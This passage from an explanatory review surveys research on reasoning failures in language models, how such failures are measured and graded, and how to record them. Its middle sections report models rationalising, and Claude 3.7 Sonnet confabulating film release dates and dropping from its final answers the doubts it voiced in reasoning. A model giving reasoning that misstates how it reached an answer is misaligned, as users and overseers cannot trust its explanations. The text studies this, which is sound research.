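| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning at length | 0.04% | – |

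These rates are far below the 33% that Jung and colleagues found, but the figures aren't comparable. Jung's team counted any matching pair of verdicts on deliberately misleading questions, while Arcuschin's counted only stable patterns.

The smallest rates are the least certain. When one of the researchers reread 300 pairs that had passed the filter for ambiguous questions, about 2% still looked ambiguous, which is more than the measured rate for most models. One of the pairs counted against Claude 3.7 Sonnet concerned the area of Mérida, which is 27 or 59 square kilometres depending on the source. Stricter filtering had already lowered the range of rates from the 3.2–19.6% reported in earlier versions of the study. Ambiguity can hardly explain GPT-4o-mini's 13.49%, but rates of a fraction of a percent may not be distinguishable from zero.

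Claude's rate of contradictory pairs was only 0.04% partly because it sometimes declined to answer. With a short limit on its reasoning, it declined at least once in ten attempts on 27.1% of the questions. With a limit more than 60 times as long, it did so on only 6.5%, and its rate of contradictory pairs rose to 0.25%. Claude evidently used some of the extra reasoning to invent grounds for an answer. Explicitly allowing models to answer "N/A" lowered the rate for four of the five models the researchers tried it on, but only from 13.49% to 12.81% for GPT-4o-mini.

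Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the pattern as rationalisation, in which the model leans towards yes or no from the start and then produces reasoning to justify that answer. They acknowledge that the order of the names could instead affect which facts the model recalls. In that case, Gemini might have recalled one edition of *The Great Hunt* for the first question and another for the second, and reasoned from each without rationalising.

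Recall can't explain the pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. These made up a median of 18% of the contradictory pairs in models that had at least 30 such contradictory pairs. In about half of the pairs, only the facts changed, so recall could still explain them. The researchers also used the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B before it began its answer to predict about two thirds of the variation in how strongly it leaned towards yes on different types of question. That figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of many positions in the network. The result suggests that part of the lean comes before the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the lean caused the reasoning to go wrong.

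One case looks much more like confabulation than recall. Using extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said in 25 of 25 attempts that the Hindi film *Taal* came out later than the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 of 25 that it came out earlier. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but it dated *Puratchikkaaran* to 1990 in one answer that put *Taal* later and to 2013 in one that put *Taal* earlier. When asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran* without extended reasoning, Claude said it had no specific information. It expressed some doubt about the dates in its reasoning in 32% of the attempts, but never in its final answers.

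Published rates for this test cover models only up to 2025. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports many further cases of misleading reasoning in Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, with no hint planted in the prompt. In one, the model wrote that it chose a television show because the show was famous. The study collected varied examples and did not measure how often models answer yes to both of two opposite questions.

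Yoon and colleagues found a similar bias when they asked newer models negated questions, which call for a name rather than a verdict with reasons. The models erred more often when their default answer was the one they had to avoid. For example, a model that favours "Paris" in negated questions about capital cities will do well on Spain and badly on France.

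## How the failures were documented, and what each method can show

Many of these failures first appeared in a few striking answers. Song and colleagues say such research usually starts with a simple, intuitive test that produces a glaring error, and larger, more systematic tests then check how general the error is. Work on nonsense questions, for example, began with Lacker's informal sessions with GPT-3 and later moved to benchmarks that cover many models. Work on how BERT handles arguments began instead with a score so high that Niven and Kao became suspicious of it.

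Most of the evidence comes from five methods, which support different kinds of claims.

| Method | Examples | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | How it goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datasets with altered copies | Niven and Kao's reversed arguments, HANS, ParaRel | Whether answers change when they should and stay the same when they should | Whether the model could do the task with other training or another prompt | The alteration produces odd English or changes more than the tester intended |
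| Automatic search for contradictions | Camburu and colleagues, Jang and colleagues | That contradictions exist, even where reading by hand finds none | How often users would meet one, or whether the decision or the explanation is at fault | The program misses contradictions in unexpected wording and counts pairs that could both be true |
| Published transcripts | Marcus and Davis, Lacker, Hofstadter and Bender | That a model gave a certain answer at least once | How often it does so, or that it lacks an ability | Testers select the prompts or outputs and leave out the settings |
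| Benchmarks | GSM8K, the original argument task, GPT-3's sums | How accurate a model is on a fixed set of questions | Why it was right or wrong | Questions contain spurious cues, appear in the training data or have wrong reference answers |
| Hand-graded explanations | Wei and colleagues, Ye and Durrett, Jung and colleagues | Whether a stated reason supports the answer or agrees with the text | Whether that reason produced the answer | Samples are small, and graders apply the labels differently |

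Altered copies of test items give the best evidence about causes because they change only one thing. When Niven and Kao tested BERT on adversarial arguments, for example, they didn't need to know which cues it was using. Finding two statements that truly conflict shows that a model has contradicted itself, but a search that finds none doesn't show that the model is consistent, because the program may have looked in the wrong places.

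Transcripts are weak evidence of how often a model fails, since six printed failures could come from six attempts or six hundred. Marcus and Davis kept no record of the prompts they dropped. But a set of transcripts can contain a small controlled test, as with their four stories about juice.

### Do graders mean the same thing?

Hand grading only works if different graders would give an answer the same label. In their survey, Song and colleagues classify failures in two ways. They separate reasoning that involves physical interaction with the world from reasoning that doesn't, and divide the second kind into intuitive reasoning and reasoning that follows formal rules. They also distinguish failures that are fundamental to how the models are built, failures limited to one field of application, and failures of robustness, in which small changes to a question upset the result. These categories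 overlap. For example, the survey treats human-like biases as fundamental failures that also make models less robust. The overlap matters little in a literature survey, but it makes failures harder to count.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, ran into this trouble while trying to measure "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. For instance, a model might write that a shop closes early on Fridays but then calculate with full opening hours for every day. Twelve models solved school-level word problems in eleven languages, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 5, graded all 2,316 solutions.

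Half of the 1,546 wrong solutions showed signs of more than one kind of failure, but the program labelled each with only the first category that fitted. Collapse was the most common label for all twelve models when the program checked for it first. Checking first for "drift", an error in a later step that spoils the rest, made drift the most common label for eleven of them. Across all possible orders of checking, the share of failures labelled as collapse ranged from 26% to 76%.

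Beesetty then compared the automatic grader with other graders, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Native speakers of the eleven languages judged 142 solutions to be wrong and decided whether each was a case of collapse:

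| | Native speaker: collapse | Native speaker: not collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic grader: collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Automatic grader: not collapse | 14 | 34 |

They agreed with the automatic grader on 72 of the 142 solutions, or 50.7%. That may sound like moderate agreement. But the grader used the label for 66.2% of the solutions and the native speakers for 36.6%, so if the two sets of labels had nothing to do with each other, they would still match in

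0.662 × 0.366 + 0.338 × 0.634 ≈ 45.7%

of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09.

The native speakers and two other AI models all agreed closely with the automatic grader on whether an answer was correct (kappas from 0.85 to 0.93), but agreement was much lower on whether a failure was a case of collapse (kappas from 0.05 to 0.35).

A further check suggests that the model's low agreement with people came from its instructions, rather than from the category being too vague to use. A second native speaker of each language labelled the same 142 solutions. The first and second groups of speakers agreed at a kappa of 0.66, leaving out 21 solutions that the second group found unclear. When Claude Sonnet 5 received the instructions written for people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. The model's original instructions had defined collapse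 more broadly and told it to look for evidence of every kind of failure. However, both groups of people had seen the same example of collapse, so they may have agreed partly because it led them to the same narrow reading.

Some of the disagreement came from faulty questions. One problem was to find what percentage of 900 puppies have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the fact that one owner's 702 puppies were spotted, which changed the answer from 89% to 11%. Models that answered 11% had solved the problem as translated, but the automatic grader usually recorded a reasoning failure.

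The label "confabulated" has similar difficulties, because it combines several judgements. Graders can check whether a reason contradicts the text, but they have only their impression of whether it sounds sincere. The transcript doesn't show whether the reason played any part in producing the answer, so two graders could agree perfectly on this point and both be wrong. It helps to report such judgements separately, as Jung and colleagues did with the three faults they found in GPT-3's explanations. The shares overlapped because an explanation could have more than one fault, but they didn't depend on the order in which the faults were checked.

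### Old failures and current models

Even a well-documented failure misleads readers if they attribute it to the wrong model. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that this happened often in research on language processing. Underclaiming means making the best systems look less capable than they are.

Bowman's main example is a 2017 paper by Robin Jia and Percy Liang about SQuAD, a test in which a model answers questions about a passage. They added misleading text to the passages, which fooled many of the leading models but not people. Papers were still citing this result years later as a weakness of current systems. One of them, from 2020, was by Tal Linzen, who had helped to create HANS. By then, newer models had done much better on the same two sets of altered passages:

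| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | Altered passages, harder set | Altered passages, easier set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasoNet (several networks combined) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one. The gap to a perfect score roughly halved in two years, from 61 to 31 points on the harder set and from 50 to 23 on the easier one. The misleading text still lowered XLNet's score on the harder set by 20 points, compared with 42 for ReasoNet.

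Analysis of newer models was also slow to appear. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a major 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. A survey of such literature would therefore compare the successes of new models with the weaknesses of old ones. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance with few training examples, while DeBERTa, a 2020 model with a very similar design, reached 96%. Many researchers could have added a newer model with little extra work, though Bowman accepted that careful analysis takes time and that reproducing an earlier effect may require an older model.

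Bowman also criticizes tests built from a model's own errors. If a model answers 95% of 10,000 questions correctly, a tester can collect the 500 it got wrong into a test on which it scores 0%, and a similar model will probably do badly too. The score reflects how the tester chose the questions and is almost no evidence of the model's overall ability. A careful person could also score 0% on a test built this way, because people often disagree about the right label and any departure from the majority counts as an error. Bowman found a paper that had used results from such a test to claim that language models ignore negation. Ettinger and Kassner and Schütze provide better evidence for that claim about BERT, because they did not choose their sentences based on BERT's errors.

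Bowman thought underclaiming could backfire, even if it seems harmlessly cautious or useful for discouraging reckless use of AI. A company that sees a system working well for its purposes has little reason to trust researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased. Researchers who underrate current systems may also waste effort on problems that newer models no longer have, and leave society poorly prepared for more capable and possibly dangerous systems.

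Bowman acknowledged that hype was real and harmful, and thought it was probably worst in company publicity and the media. It also appeared in research papers, including one from 2018 that greatly overstated its case by claiming that machine translation had reached human parity. The early test results on BERT and GPT-3 were useful for answering such claims, as long as people reported them as results about those models.

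Five years later, the delay is still a problem, although BERT is now studied less often. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), BERT, GPT-3 and others of their generation were the newest models in only 3.4% of 5,775 medical papers. But by mid-2026 the average paper appeared about a year and a half after the release of the newest model it named. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, found that 97% of that year's publications on models with an identifiable successor came out after the successor did. Faster peer review would help only a little, because four in five of the journal articles that appeared after a successor were already out of date when the journal received them.

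Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, compared the models tested in each paper with the best one available at the time. In the median paper, the gap was about 1.3 times the difference in capability between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure relies heavily on estimated test dates, and the gap was only a third as large in the 746 papers that stated the date. They also estimated that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. As they point out, a result from an outdated model may still hold for newer ones, but someone has to rerun the test to find out.

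### People also reason badly

A model's error rate means little unless we know how people do on the same task. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, objected that critics often measured models against an ideal of abstract logic that people don't meet either. Many people accept that if all students read and some readers write essays, then some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept that if all students read and some readers are professors, then some students are professors. Both arguments are invalid and have the same form, but only the first has a believable conclusion. In a 1983 study, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

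Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, showed a similar bias when given no solved examples. It mostly judged whether an argument was valid by whether its conclusion was believable, regardless of the logic.

Another task uses four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, a person has to turn over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose the 3 instead of the 7, and even mathematicians have scored below 50%. People do far better when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum drinking age.

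In a later version of the study, Dasgupta and colleagues gave new problems of this kind to people and to several models. Each answer had to name exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. Most people did no better than that, even with realistic rules. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic ones. The models were right more often than people, and they too did better with realistic rules. When they were wrong, people tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions, while models more often picked a card to which the rule did not apply.

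The result of comparing a model with humans therefore depends on which people take part and how hard they try. HANS had already shown a wide gap in performance between crowdworkers and linguists.

As models improve, their mistakes may become more like people's. In *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) gave three OpenAI models 61 problems for which a theory of human reasoning predicts people's answers, including their mistakes. In one problem, a hand of cards contains at least an ace and a queen, or else at least a king and a jack. It also contains an ace. Most people conclude that there is a queen, but the hand could be an ace, a king and a jack. The table shows the results when the models had to say what follows. The figures for the remaining errors were calculated from the other two rows.

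| Answer | GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Mistake that the theory predicts | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Other mistake | 26% | 19% | 2% |

The predicted mistakes almost doubled from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while nearly all the other mistakes disappeared. GPT-4 also gave more correct answers, so it did not reason worse overall. When the researchers instead asked whether the mistaken conclusion followed, the rate of predicted mistakes barely changed, from 18% for GPT-3 to 20% for GPT-4. The figures probably understate GPT-4's progress, because a correct answer counted even if the justification was nonsense, as it often was with GPT-3.

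Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested 38 models on 383 new problems that a program generated to provoke human-like fallacies. Models that users rated more highly did not solve more problems correctly, but a larger share of their errors were the predicted fallacies, with a modest correlation (0.36). Dasgupta and colleagues pointed out that people may find such errors especially hard to notice because people share the same biases.

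### Models that outsiders can no longer test

Researchers can no longer add some of the controls that the early tests lacked, because OpenAI shut down davinci, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page. Microsoft let customers who already used text-davinci-002 on its cloud service keep using it until 14 June 2024, according to *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. OpenAI recommended davinci-002 as a replacement for davinci, but it is a different model despite its name, and OpenAI scheduled it for shutdown on 28 September 2026.

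Nobody outside OpenAI can now run the original GPT-3, so other researchers can't, for example, give it Marcus and Davis's multiple-choice question with bleach in place of grape juice. They can still regrade the published answers or count them in new ways.

The developers of BERT and GPT-2 published the models' weights, which are the trained parameters, so anyone can download these models and rerun the old tests or devise new ones. This allowed Shivagunde and colleagues to check Ettinger's findings about BERT on much larger sets of sentences in 2023. Meta also published the weights of most of its OPT models and offered the largest one to researchers on request. That model is as large as GPT-3, but it did worse than davinci on Ye and Durrett's artificial sentences, so tests on it can't simply replace tests on GPT-3.

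### What a record of a failure needs

Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether that model is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. The rule is for failures because researchers usually try to repeat a success with the next generation of models but seldom try to repeat a failure.

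Many papers still leave out more basic facts. Only 18.4% of the full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor examined gave the date of the test. They also cite a review of 159 medical papers in leading journals, of which 97% named the model version but only 49% gave the exact prompt and 15% dealt with randomness in the output. For a failure to remain useful after the model has gone, the record should include:

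- the exact model version, such as "text-davinci-002" and not just "GPT-3"
- the date of the test, since a company can change the model behind a name
- the full prompt and all settings, including the temperature and any instruction to reason step by step
- every output, with the successes and the prompts that the tester dropped
- controls, such as a nearly identical question with a different right answer
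- results from people who received the same questions and instructions, with a note of who they were
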